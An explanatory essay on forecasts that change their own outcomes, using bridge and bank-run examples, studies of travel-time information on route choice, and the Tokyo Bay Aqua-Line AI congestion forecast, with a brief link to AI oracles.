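# Predictions that change their own outcomes: evidence from traffic route guidance and its bearing on AI oracles

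## How a published forecast can change what it forecasts

A forecast about people can change the outcome it describes, because people hear it and act on it. When a traffic service announces a jam, some drivers take another road, and the jam may never form. A newspaper that reports rumours about a bank can frighten depositors into emptying it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this effect performativity in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of machine-learning work on the subject. They trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible. Morgenstern thought that any forecast with enough authority to reach the public would set off economic activity that would spoil the forecast.

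The problem has recently come up again with AI oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions and take no other action. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) describes the hope that a system that only reports its beliefs cannot develop a drive to reshape the world. But Heitzig also points out that people read the reports and act on them.

### A bridge and 1,000 drivers

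Suppose that 1,000 drivers cross a river every morning, either by a bridge or by a tunnel a little further off. On a morning without any forecast, 900 of them take the bridge. A traffic service now begins to publish, before the rush hour, the share x of drivers that it expects on the bridge. Drivers read the figure, some of them change their plans, and a share r(x) takes the bridge. The rule r is the reaction function: for every forecast the service might publish, it gives the outcome that follows. To have something to calculate with, let the rule be

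r(x) = 0.9 − 0.5x

so that every extra 100 drivers in the forecast persuade 50 to use the tunnel.

| Published share | Drivers forecast on the bridge | Drivers who then take it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 750 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 450 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 |

The natural figure to publish is 0.9, since that is the outcome when nobody reacts to the forecast. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes a private prediction, which has no effect on events, from a public one, which may. The figure 0.9 is correct as a private prediction, but once drivers read it, only 450 turn up, half the number forecast.

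Publishing 0.45 instead does not help, because 675 drivers then take the bridge. The service needs a consistent forecast, meaning one that is still right after people have reacted to it. To find it, the service solves x = 0.9 − 0.5x, which gives 1.5x = 0.9 and x = 0.6. Publishing 0.6 moves 300 drivers into the tunnel and leaves 600 on the bridge, as forecast. Mathematicians call a consistent forecast a fixed point of the reaction function, and Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, use the same term for an oracle's predictions.

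If the service publishes 0.7, ten points above the accurate forecast of 0.6, 550 drivers come and the error is fifteen points, because the higher figure deters some drivers. With this reaction function, the error is always one and a half times the distance between the published figure and 0.6.

A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the predicted outcome less likely, and self-fulfilling if publishing it makes that outcome more likely. Warnings of a crowded bridge are self-defeating because the more crowding the service forecasts, the less there is. A forecast can be self-defeating by this definition and still be accurate. The warning at 0.6, for example, also drives people off the bridge, and it is exactly right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses "self-defeating prophecy" more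 narrowly, for a forecast that causes itself to be incorrect, which would cover 0.9 but not 0.6.

### The existence result of 1954

Morgenstern in effect denied that consistent forecasts exist, at least in economics. Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in 1954 using the price of a commodity, which depends on the price that suppliers expect. Herbert Simon, in a separate paper that year, used election polls. Voters may drift towards the candidate whom a poll puts ahead (a bandwagon effect) or towards the one who trails (an underdog effect), so publishing an accurate poll can shift opinion before polling day. All three concluded that at least one consistent forecast exists if the reaction function is continuous and the quantity being forecast stays within a bounded range.

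When the forecast is a single number, such as the share of drivers on a bridge, the proof can be drawn in a square, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it. The horizontal axis shows the published share and the vertical axis shows the share that results, both from 0 to 1. The two shares are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction function is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. It must start on or above the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at 0 and no share is lower, and it must end on or below the diagonal, because the diagonal ends at 1 and no share is higher. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the meeting point is a consistent forecast. In the bridge example, the curve starts at 0.9, ends at 0.4 and meets the diagonal at 0.6.

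When a forecast consists of several numbers, such as the shares of traffic on five roads, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead of a square. This result in topology gives the same conclusion in any number of dimensions.

The argument holds however strongly people react to the forecast, in whichever direction, and even if the curve rises and falls along the way. But its two conditions need a closer look, and so does something the theorem leaves out.

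Boundedness is a mild assumption when the forecast is a share or a probability, since both lie between 0 and 1, but it can fail for prices. If sellers always charged a dollar more than the announced price, however high that price was, no announcement would come true.

Continuity is a stronger requirement: a small change in the published figure must never cause a sudden large change in what people do. A crowd of drivers who differ in their patience with queues may come close to this, since each small rise in the forecast sends only a few more of them into the tunnel. Drivers can only change course one at a time, so a forecast for 1,000 of them could be right to within about one driver, which is accurate enough for a traffic service. A decision-maker who acts only above a threshold breaks the requirement. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which policy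 makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. If the forecaster publishes 0.8, they act and few people fall ill. If the forecaster publishes 0.3, they do nothing and many fall ill. Every possible forecast from 0 to 1 is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

In that example, the forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing a conditional forecast, "many infections without distancing, few with it", both parts of which stay true whatever the policy makers do. Such a forecast is more useful to a reader who decides the matter alone than to drivers. A driver who learns how long the bridge takes with 600 cars on it, and how long with 900, still has to guess what the other 999 drivers will do.

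Thresholds are common outside pandemics too. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors, who often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off. An abrupt change in the reaction at a threshold need not make forecasts much less accurate. In another of Perdomo's examples, the probability of an event ends up one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and one point below it otherwise. Every forecast is therefore wrong, but only by one point. Perdomo also shows that a forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average. So when no consistent forecast exists, the best available one may still be badly wrong or almost right, and the size of the error has to be checked separately.

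The theorem also doesn't show how to find the consistent forecast. The traffic service found 0.6 by solving an equation, which it could do only because it knew r. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that this is demanding, because a forecaster must know every equation in the model and how far people will believe the forecast. The degree of belief matters because the consistent forecast changes with it.

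In the bridge example, suppose the informed share, the fraction of drivers who receive the forecast, is one half instead of one. The reaction function becomes 0.9 − 0.25x, and the consistent forecast rises from 0.6 to 0.72. If the service wrongly assumes that every driver receives the forecast, it will publish 0.6, and 750 drivers will take the bridge instead of the predicted 600.

The problem is worse for elections, because even the direction of voters' reaction to a forecast is in doubt. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* describes a continuing dispute over whether early leaders normally widen their lead or lose some of it. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, find differing views in the literature on how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are. A proof that some forecast would stay correct after publication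 is of little use to pollsters who don't know whether predicting a higher vote share for a candidate will raise or lower that share.

Later economists also narrowed the result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of general exchange under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. Three decades after the original work, Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, restated its claim with some care, writing that in most cases of self-defeating public predictions, at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually".

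The 1954 papers answered Morgenstern's charge of impossibility, but they did not give a traffic service a forecast it could publish. Perdomo has since partly filled this gap by proving that a forecaster who can publish, observe the result and adjust many times can efficiently learn to make forecasts that are right on average. The forecaster does not need to know the reaction function beforehand, and the function may be discontinuous. The result is more useful to a service that publishes every morning than to someone who has to issue a single warning about a single event.

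### One consistent forecast or several

The theorem promises at least one consistent forecast. How many there are depends mainly on the direction in which people react.

If the reaction function is continuous and falls as the forecast rises, exactly one forecast will come true when published. The pencil argument shows that the curve meets the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. Beyond that point the diagonal rises and the curve falls, so they can't meet again. Drivers who avoid crowds produce a function of this kind. Palacio-Vera uses the term "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, with the choice between two routes as the standard example. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, the standard example.

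The bank run was also the original example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term the sociologist Robert Merton coined in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Biggs (2011) describes the sequence in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws money. A second sees the withdrawal, comes to the same belief and withdraws too. A third now has two withdrawals as evidence. Eventually the bank fails, although it might have been sound at the start.

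Suppose an analyst publishes the probability of a run on a bank this month. If the published figure is below 0.5, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.2. If it is 0.5 or higher, so many depositors hurry to withdraw their money that the chance is 0.98. The analyst's forecast is therefore correct if it is either 0.2 or 0.98, and wrong otherwise. For example, a forecast of 0.4 leads to a chance of 0.2.

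Neither of the two is the real probability of a run until the analyst has decided what to publish. Palacio-Vera reaches a similar conclusion about groups made up of trackers, where a correct public prediction can be possible if people fully believe it, even when a correct private one is not. In that model the curve lies along the diagonal, so anything a fully trusted forecaster announces comes true.

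The problem will not show up in the record of outcomes either. If the analyst publishes 0.98 and the bank collapses, everyone will conclude that the analyst saw trouble coming. Biggs makes this misunderstanding part of the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which at least some of those involved think that the belief reflected the facts when it produced them. The test is whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Here it would have, but nobody can observe what would have happened that month if the analyst had published 0.2.

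The bank's reaction function jumps at 0.5, so the 1954 theorem does not cover it. It still has two consistent forecasts, while the pandemic example had none. The difference is the direction of the jump. A curve that never falls can only jump upwards, so it cannot get from above the diagonal on the left of the square to below it on the right without meeting the diagonal somewhere. The pandemic curve jumps downwards, so it can pass the diagonal without meeting it. The general result is the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which, as Heitzig explains, requires monotonicity instead of continuity.

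A rising reaction function can have just one consistent forecast. For example, 0.2 + 0.5x has only one, at 0.4. A rising function can have several only if, somewhere along the range, people respond so strongly that a one-point rise in the published figure raises the outcome by at least one point, as easily happens in a panic.

Suppose the jump is smoothed, so that the chance of a run stays at 0.2 for published figures up to 0.4, rises in a straight line to 0.98 at 0.6, and stays there. The figures 0.2 and 0.98 are still consistent, but so is a third figure between them, about 0.469, where the rising line crosses the diagonal.

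### Accurate, stable, good

People who praise or criticise a public forecast may be judging whether it is accurate after publication, whether it is stable when the forecaster reissues it, or whether the outcome is good. A forecast can meet one of these standards and fail another, even in examples as small as these.

A forecast is accurate if the published figure matches what follows. The bridge forecast of 0.6 is accurate, as are all three smoothed bank-run forecasts. But an accurate forecast can be of little use. In Perdomo's one-point example, the forecaster who hovers around 0.5 is right on average, yet readers learn no more than they would from a coin toss. A forecast of 0 would have been slightly wrong, since the event would then have had a 0.01 chance of happening, but readers would have known almost for certain that it would not happen.

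Stability matters when a forecaster does not know the reaction function and publishes each outcome as the next forecast. Starting from 0.9, the traffic service would publish 0.45 the next day, then 0.675, then about 0.56, and gradually approach 0.6, though if drivers reacted more strongly the forecasts would keep swinging. The middle forecast for the bank, 0.469, is accurate, but an analyst who updates this way will settle on it only by starting exactly there. An analyst who starts at 0.48 will find a chance of about 0.51, publish that, find 0.64, publish that, and eventually reach 0.98. One who starts at 0.46 will move down to 0.2 in the same way.

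A forecast's consistency and stability have little to do with whether the outcome is good. For the bank, 0.2 and 0.98 are equally consistent and both are stable, but depositors would much prefer the analyst to publish 0.2. A reward for accuracy can favour 0.98 because it is closer to certainty. When the pandemic forecaster publishes 0.8, few people fall ill as a result, and the forecast is badly wrong. Boeken and colleagues make the general point that the correctness of a forecast need not align with the desirability of the outcome. The bridge formula, 0.9 − 0.5x, does not include travel times, so it cannot show whether people get to work any sooner with 600 cars on the bridge and 400 in the tunnel than they did with 900 and 100.

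## Two roads with live travel times: how information makes traffic swing

A traffic service can measure how long recent trips on each of two roads took, show both times on a sign or in an app, and let drivers choose, all without forecasting anything. But a driver who reads "bridge 20 minutes, tunnel 25" treats the figures as a forecast of the trip ahead. The service is then publishing each outcome as the next forecast, as the bridge forecaster did, but every few minutes instead of once a day.

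### Why a live travel time is already old

Suppose two identical roads, A and B, each take 20 minutes when traffic splits evenly. The service can time a trip only when the car finishes it, so the travel time on the sign at 8:00 is for a car that set off at about 7:40. A driver who reads the sign at 8:00 will be on the road until about 8:20. Now suppose slightly too many cars took A at 7:40, and the sign at 8:00 shows 22 minutes for A and 20 for B.

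Every driver who now reaches the fork picks B, which is a sensible choice for any one of them. B starts to fill, but its posted time doesn't begin to climb until the first of these cars reach the end at about 8:20. By then B holds twenty minutes' worth of extra cars, while A has had hardly any new traffic and looks very quick. Drivers switch to A, which fills up while the crowd on B is still working its way out. The drivers' reaction to a two-minute imbalance has produced a much larger one.

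Faster measurement removes only part of the delay. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* that some of the delay comes from measuring and updating, but some comes from the trip itself. A driver may not reach the busy stretch until well after choosing the route, and by then other drivers have made choices that no measurement could have included when the driver chose.

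### The two-route simulation

Wahle, Bazzan and colleagues (2000) simulated this situation on a computer in *Decision dynamics in a traffic scenario*. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2009) later reused the design in *Prediction feedback in intelligent traffic systems*, which describes it step by step. Two routes of equal length start from one entrance. At each time step, a new car appears there and picks a route. "Dynamic" drivers take the route with the shorter travel time on an information board, while "static" drivers ignore the board and pick at random. When a car reaches the end of its route, the board displays its travel time.

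The cars follow the Nagel–Schreckenberg model, a simple, standard traffic model that divides a road into 7.5-metre cells. In each time step, a car speeds up a little if it is below the speed limit, slows down if it would otherwise hit the car in front, sometimes brakes at random, and then moves forward. These rules are enough to reproduce stop-and-go waves and jams that have no visible cause.

Travel times on the two routes swung out of phase, with one route slow while the other was fast, according to the summary in *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (Davis, 2009). Since the routes are identical, good information should have kept their travel times equal and steady. Wahle and colleagues concluded that information meant to spread the cars more efficiently can destabilise traffic, and that it lowered the system's overall performance. Wahle's doctoral thesis, *Information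 in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, attributes the loss to an "effect of concentration", in which informed drivers bunch together on one road.

This design leaves an information board almost no room to improve traffic, because drivers who choose between two identical roads at random already split about evenly. The board can easily make things worse. If the roads had different capacities, or if there had been an accident on one of them, uninformed drivers would split badly, and even late information might be better than none.

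The kind of information matters too, according to the thesis. Dong and colleagues compared several kinds in a version where half the drivers followed the board and both routes fed into a single exit. One board showed travel times, another the average speed on each road, and another a congestion score that gave extra weight to long queues. Traffic flow swung visibly with all three, even though the speeds and scores were current. The swings shrank when the board showed the congestion that a simulation predicted 60 time steps ahead. More cars also got through with that board than with any other, but the roads held far more cars and their average speed was the lowest of the four.

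To test whether the swings depend on having identical roads, Davis simulated a two-lane freeway, with a stalled car blocking one lane, and a slower bypass. Drivers took the bypass when its posted time was shorter. The travel time on the freeway swung with a period of about 1,000 seconds, while the time on the bypass hardly changed. Davis varied the length of the road, the position of the stalled car and the amount of traffic, and the swings appeared whenever congestion on the freeway pushed drivers onto the bypass.

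Davis was looking for a user equilibrium (the "Wardrop equilibrium" of the title), a division of traffic in which no driver can save time by changing route alone. It may not have been attainable on this freeway. Without the bypass, the average travel time jumped when the incoming traffic rose from 455 to 460 vehicles per hour in each lane, because a jam formed at the stalled car. To be exactly as slow as the bypass, the freeway would have had to stay between flowing freely and jamming, a state that appears to be unstable. The continuity condition in the 1954 theorem rules out such jumps. So old information may not have been the only cause of these swings, and Davis found that their period depended mainly on how long the jam took to clear.

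Counting cars worked better than timing them. The number of cars on the freeway rose before the travel time did, by roughly the duration of a trip. Davis sent cars to the bypass whenever it held fewer cars than the freeway, and this settled the traffic. But the control system was hypothetical, and every driver in it obeyed.

### Rebroadcasting the last outcome

The bridge and tunnel show how strong a reaction has to be before rebroadcasting fails. In the earlier example, the share of drivers on the bridge was 0.9 − 0.5x when the service published x. Now let drivers react three times as strongly:

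r(x) = 1.5 − 1.5x

with any result above 1 counted as 1 and any result below 0 counted as 0, since the bridge can't carry more than all of the drivers or fewer than none. The consistent forecast is 0.6, as before. Suppose that in both cases the service starts by publishing 0.7 and then publishes each morning's outcome as the forecast for the next.

| Morning | Published share, weaker reaction (0.9 − 0.5x) | Published share, stronger reaction (1.5 − 1.5x) |
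|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 1 |

With the weaker reaction, the distance from 0.6 halves every morning. With the stronger one, it grows by half every morning, from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.225 and so on, and the share of drivers taking the bridge alternates between above and below 0.6 until it reaches 0 or 1. After that, the service announces on alternate mornings that everyone will take the bridge and that nobody will, and the opposite happens each time.

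Which of these happens depends on the slope of the reaction function. Each round multiplies the error by the slope, so errors shrink towards zero if the slope is between −1 and 1 and grow if it is steeper. At exactly −1, errors stay the same size and the forecasts alternate forever, for example between 0.7 and 0.5. If the reaction function is a curve, its slope at the consistent forecast determines what happens to small errors.

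The swings arise because the service looks for 0.6 by publishing the last result to drivers who react strongly to it. There are two simple ways to reduce them. First, suppose half the drivers never look at the forecast and always split 60 to 40 between bridge and tunnel. The overall reaction function becomes 1.05 − 0.75x, which is shallow enough for the swings to shrink, and the published shares run 0.7, 0.525, 0.656, 0.558 and approach 0.6. Alternatively, everyone reads the forecast, but the service publishes the midpoint between its last forecast and the last outcome. After 0.7 it publishes 0.575 and then 0.606. Both methods have a drawback when conditions really change, for example when the tunnel loses a lane. If fewer drivers read the forecast, fewer will respond to the change, and a service that averages will take longer to report it.

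### How much delay traffic can tolerate

In real traffic, cars arrive continuously and a crowded road takes time to empty. Krall and colleagues built a model with both features. The number of cars N on each road rises as cars enter and falls as they leave, and the travel time grows steeply with N:

travel time = t₀ × (e^(N/N₀) − 1) / (N/N₀)

Here t₀ is the travel time on an empty road and N₀ measures the road's capacity. Cars leave at a rate of N divided by the travel time. At first, adding cars raises this rate, but beyond a certain point traffic slows so much that adding more lowers it. Each road therefore has a calm state, to which it returns after small disturbances, and a tipping point past which cars enter faster than they leave and the jam keeps growing.

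Drivers choose between the two roads by the logit rule, a common formula. Most take the faster road, and the majority grows with the difference in travel time. With the setting Krall and colleagues use, 73 per cent of drivers take the faster road when the difference equals the time a trip takes on an empty road. The travel times drivers see are out of date by a fixed delay.

When the delay is short, a small imbalance between the roads swings back and forth, then dies out. If the delay exceeds a critical value, the swings grow until one road crosses its tipping point and jams. Almost every new driver then picks the other road, which jams too. This can happen even when the two roads together could easily carry the traffic.

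The critical delay can be calculated from the equations. In the main example, traffic runs at about 85 per cent of the two roads' capacity, and small swings start to grow once the information is about 5.5 empty-road trips old, or more than three trips at the actual speed of the traffic. Below roughly three-quarters of capacity, small swings don't grow however long the delay. A sign that shows the travel times of cars that have finished the trip has a delay of about one trip, which makes small swings grow only when traffic is within about 2 per cent of full capacity.

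That is fairly reassuring, but it depends on drivers reacting mildly. If they respond more sharply to differences in travel time, the critical delay gets shorter. The dynamic drivers in Wahle and colleagues' simulation are an extreme case, since they all take the road with the shorter posted time even if the difference is one second.

Krall and colleagues study the same two remedies. They replaced the latest travel times with times based on average traffic over a longer period, and the effect depended on how old the information already was. When the delay was 10 times as long as a trip on an empty road, averaging almost always let the roads carry more traffic without jamming. When it was 5 times as long, only long averaging periods helped. When it was the same length as the trip, averaging always made things worse, because an average includes older data and so adds to the delay. Davis's posted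 times were also averages, with each new car counting for a tenth of the posted figure. The sign therefore reflected roughly the last ten cars, which pass in less than a minute, far too short a period to calm swings that lasted a quarter of an hour.

Their other remedy is to have fewer drivers follow the recommendations. In the model, this can prevent the jam because uninformed drivers keep using the road that informed drivers leave. Krall and colleagues report that both remedies also work in a simulation of individual cars on a grid of streets.

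In *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas*, Nagel and Barrett wanted realistic routes for about 300,000 simulated trips on a computer map of the Dallas area. They simulated a morning, moved some of the trips to whatever routes had been fastest, and simulated the morning again. Traffic swung between alternative routes from one run to the next, notably around a large intersection. They rerouted only 20 per cent of trips after the first run and as few as 5 per cent later on. They also added errors of up to 30 per cent in either direction to the travel times each simulated driver saw, so that drivers would not all choose alike. The swings were much stronger without these errors, but the errors did not remove them, because a route that is far slower than another still looks slower to every driver.

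Traffic can swing between roads even when drivers have up-to-date information. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, model navigation apps that see the current state of every road and can redirect each driver at the next junction. The system has a user equilibrium, but they could show only that it is marginally stable, meaning that a small disturbance stays small without necessarily dying out. For two parallel highways, they found that drivers move back and forth between the two in endless cycles. Drivers in such a model shift gradually towards the faster highway. When the travel times become equal, that highway is still receiving more than its share of new cars, so it keeps filling and becomes the slower one. They propose regulating how quickly drivers react, which an app company could do by changing how often the app updates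 its suggestions.

### What people do in the laboratory

All these results depend on assumptions about how drivers choose routes. Several research groups have studied these choices by paying people to play a route-choice game.

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, ran their experiment in Bonn, mostly with law and economics students. In each session, 18 people chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. A trip took 6 + 2n units of time on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n was the number of drivers on that road. Players earned more for shorter trips. In the user equilibrium, 12 players take the main road and 6 take the side road, and every trip lasts 30 units. The system optimum, the division with the lowest total travel time, puts 11 on the main road and 7 on the side road, but it saves the group only one unit in total. In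 six sessions, players learned only their own travel time after each round. In another six, they also learned the time on the other road.

The average number of players on the side road was 5.98 in the first set of sessions and 6.06 in the second, almost exactly the equilibrium. But no group settled there. The number kept fluctuating until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9 players. According to the travel-time formulas, fluctuations of this size lengthen the average trip only slightly, from 30 units to a little under 31.

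The fluctuations also looked quite unlike the swings in the simulations. If all 18 players had chased the faster road, the side road would have been packed in one round and empty in the next. Instead, the fluctuations were slightly smaller than if every player had chosen at random with the equilibrium odds, which would give a standard deviation of 1.98. Traffic also fluctuated a little less when players saw both travel times than when they saw only their own. Selten and colleagues suggest this is because players who saw only their own time had to try the other road now and then to learn its travel time.

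The fluctuations may have been mild partly because people reacted in different ways. Selten and colleagues classed 44 per cent of players as direct responders, who tended to change roads after a bad trip. Another 14 per cent were contrary responders, who tended to change roads after a good trip, apparently because they expected a crowd to follow. The rest fitted neither type. Contrary responders partly cancel out direct ones, and most of the simulations did not include this variety among drivers.

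In *Volatile Decision Dynamics*, Helbing, Schönhof and Kern repeated the game with nine players and many more rounds, and tried other kinds of information. They measured overreaction, or how many more players changed roads than were needed to correct the imbalance, and found that players did overreact. After a quiet spell, one player would switch roads hoping to earn more, and others would respond, setting off a burst of switching. The quiet spells grew longer over time, so players were slowly learning to stay put.

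Showing players what they would have earned if they had switched roads themselves worked much better than reporting the payoffs on both roads. At equilibrium, with six players on one road and three on the other, everyone earned 10 points. A player who moved from the larger group to the smaller one would have made that road more crowded and earned only 4. Seeing that figure discouraged pointless moves, whereas a report of 10 points on each road suggests that a player would lose nothing by switching. Both kinds of information raised average earnings above what players earned when they saw only their own payoff, but showing them the result of switching raised earnings three times as much.

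Players overreacted least when they received individual recommendations, even though Helbing and colleagues kept changing the payoffs during that part of the experiment. Their system calculated how many players needed to move, advised that number to change roads and told the others to stay. A public sign can't do this, because everyone reads the same message. Players followed about 92 per cent of the recommendations to stay. They were less willing to move, and followed advice to move only as far as it proved reliable. When Helbing and colleagues deliberately added errors to the recommendations, random errors reduced compliance more than constant errors of the same size.

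Noussair and Qiao (2026), in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, asked how many drivers should be informed. Players were in groups of six. A trip on the wide road cost one point for each driver using it, and a trip on the narrow road cost two points for each driver using it. The best division is four drivers on the wide road and two on the narrow one, which costs each driver 4 points. After each round, informed players saw how many drivers had used each road. Uninformed players saw only their own earnings, which included a random amount, so they couldn't tell exactly how crowded their road had been. Each group played 40 rounds with nobody informed, 40 with three players informed and 40 with everybody informed, in varying order.

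Noussair and Qiao's *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025) give these average costs per trip for the first two sets of 40 rounds that the groups played:

| Players informed | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
| Three of six | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| All six | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Informing everyone was the worst policy at the start and the best by the end. With all six drivers informed, the number on the wide road also varied more than under the other policies in the early rounds and less in the late ones. The difference between informing everyone and informing no one is statistically significant in both periods. At the end, informing half the group fell between the other two policies, but its differences from them could be due to chance. Over all 40 rounds the three policies performed about equally,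 so the early losses from informing everyone roughly cancelled the later gains.

Results from the two laboratories did not fully agree on the best policy. In the 36 groups that played in China, informing everyone was clearly best in the late rounds. In the 12 American groups, informing half the players gave the lowest average cost throughout, though by the late rounds the difference from informing everyone was not statistically significant.

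In the working-paper version of *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, Noussair and Qiao (2025) report that how often groups over- or underreacted to cost differences depended only mildly on how many players had information. They found that this fits models in which people judge each road by a few remembered trips, without adjusting step by step to the latest result. The early losses therefore may not have come from overreaction that players later unlearned.

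These experiments suggest that the simulations exaggerate how uniformly people react, at least in small groups that play the same game dozens or hundreds of times. A commuter who chooses between the same two roads every day is like these experienced players. A holiday driver who follows an app through an unfamiliar city is more like a player in the first ten rounds, or a simulated driver who always takes the faster road. AI agents that run on the same model might also react more alike than people do.

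### Evidence from real roads

The large, regular swings all come from simulations and equations, including the Dallas study, which used a real street map and estimates of real trips but simulated the cars. Laboratory experiments with groups of six to 18 people have produced smaller, irregular fluctuations. None of these studies shows travel information causing a swing on a public road.

Bianchin and Pasqualetti write that others have recently observed oscillating congestion, and they combine simulations with data from highway sensors. However, sensor readings that alternately rise and fall on two highways would not be enough to show that apps were responsible, because accidents, traffic lights and waves of commuters can have the same effect.

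Researchers have also tested travel information on real drivers. *Route Preferences and the Value of Travel-Time Information for Motorists* notes that most work on the benefits of travel information relies on theory or simulation, and reports a field test in which 117 people drove the same trip in their own cars by five different routes. *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* describes another real-world experiment, in which the effect of information differed considerably between drivers and between trips. This variation should weaken swings by keeping drivers from all switching roads at once. But both studies looked at individual choices, and a hundred or so test drivers are too few to crowd a road. To detect a swing, researchers would need minute-by-minute traffic counts from both roads and a record of what the sign showed, ideally with the sign switched off on some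 days for comparison.

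## A public AI congestion forecast on the Tokyo Bay crossing

The Tokyo Bay Aqua-Line is a 15-kilometre toll road across the bay between Kawasaki, just south of Tokyo, and Kisarazu, on the Boso Peninsula. At weekends people drive over from the Tokyo side to shop, play golf or sightsee, and many drive home at once in the late afternoon. On 2 December 2017 the road operator NEXCO East and the mobile phone company NTT Docomo began to publish a daily forecast of this return traffic. NEXCO East (2017) announced a four-month trial, but the service was still running in late 2025.

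The Aqua-Line forecast reaches drivers hours before they set off, unlike a live travel time. Its publishers hope drivers will change their plans in response.

### From midday crowds to evening traffic

Terada, Akatsuka and colleagues (2019), in *Avoiding Congestion on the Tokyo Bay Aqua-Line with "AI Congestion Prediction"*, explain how the forecast works. Docomo uses data from its phone network to estimate how many people are in each 500-metre square of Japan, by age, sex and home municipality. The estimate for noon is ready at about 12:20. Docomo's engineers trained a machine-learning model on past days to relate the distribution of people at noon to the traffic that followed. Each day the model uses the new noon figures for the peninsula to forecast traffic from 14:00 to midnight.

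The total number of people on the peninsula would be a poor guide to congestion on the Aqua-Line. Visitors from elsewhere in Chiba, the prefecture that includes the peninsula, hardly affect it because they don't cross the bay to get home. People at the southern tip may take a ferry, and those in the north may use another road. Golfers mostly come by car and start early, so they leave early. The model can learn such differences because its input includes where people are and where they live. It doesn't need a weather report or a list of events, since rain or a festival has already changed where people are by noon.

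A driver who checks the forecast after lunch and sees a jam at 17:00 can stay for dinner. Terada and colleagues expect that if enough drivers do this, traffic will spread out and the jam will shrink or disappear, while local businesses gain customers. The two companies therefore want the forecast to be self-defeating, and at first NEXCO East also offered coupons for shops and restaurants around Kisarazu, valid from 15:00 to 20:00 at weekends and on holidays.

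### The accuracy test

Before the launch, Docomo tested the model on traffic from January 2015 to April 2017, leaving out days with accidents or road restrictions. The engineers forecast each day using a model trained on all the other days, then compared the forecast with the traffic records. Terada and colleagues report two error rates for the model and for NEXCO East's older congestion calendar, which relies on past traffic records. The miss rate is the share of days with a jam on which none was forecast, and the false-alarm rate is the share of days with a forecast jam on which none occurred.

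| Length of jam | Misses, calendar | Misses, AI forecast | False alarms, calendar | False alarms, AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km or more | 7% | 3% | 22% | 6% |
| 10 km or more | 6% | 1% | 18% | 0% |
| 15 km or more | 2% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

These results are very good, but no driver had seen the AI forecasts, so Docomo was testing what Grunberg and Modigliani call private predictions. The test shows that the crowd at noon predicts evening traffic very well when drivers don't know the forecast. The same forecast could be badly wrong once they know it, as the figure of 0.9 was in the bridge example.

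The comparison may also be a little unfair to the calendar, because NEXCO East does publish it. If drivers avoided some of the jams it predicted, those days counted as false alarms.

A year after the launch, the companies introduced a new version that forecasts the travel time for every half-hour. NEXCO East's *Tokyo Bay Aqua-Line "AI Congestion Prediction" to Provide Travel Times Every 30 Minutes* (2018) reports a second test, which covers only periods with a predicted jam. The new forecast was wrong by 30 minutes or more in 0.8 per cent of these periods, compared with 3.7 per cent for the first version and 8.2 per cent for the calendar. The data run from January 2015 to September 2018. Drivers could read the first version's forecasts during the last ten of those months, but NEXCO East gives only one result for the whole period.

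### When a predicted jam does not appear

If the forecast persuades drivers to change their plans, its accuracy becomes hard to judge. According to Chiba Prefecture's *4th Study Meeting on Measures to Smooth Traffic on the Tokyo Bay Aqua-Line* (2024), crossing times towards Kawasaki rise sharply once traffic reaches about 2,100 vehicles an hour. Suppose 2,200 drivers intend to head home between 17:00 and 18:00, and the forecast correctly warns that this would cause a jam. If 150 of them stay for dinner because of the warning, 2,050 remain and the predicted jam doesn't form.

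Now suppose the model has overestimated the crowd. Only 2,050 drivers planned to leave in that hour, and none of them looked at the forecast. The traffic counters record 2,050 vehicles in both cases, so both forecasts count as false alarms, even though the first prevented a jam and the second was wrong.

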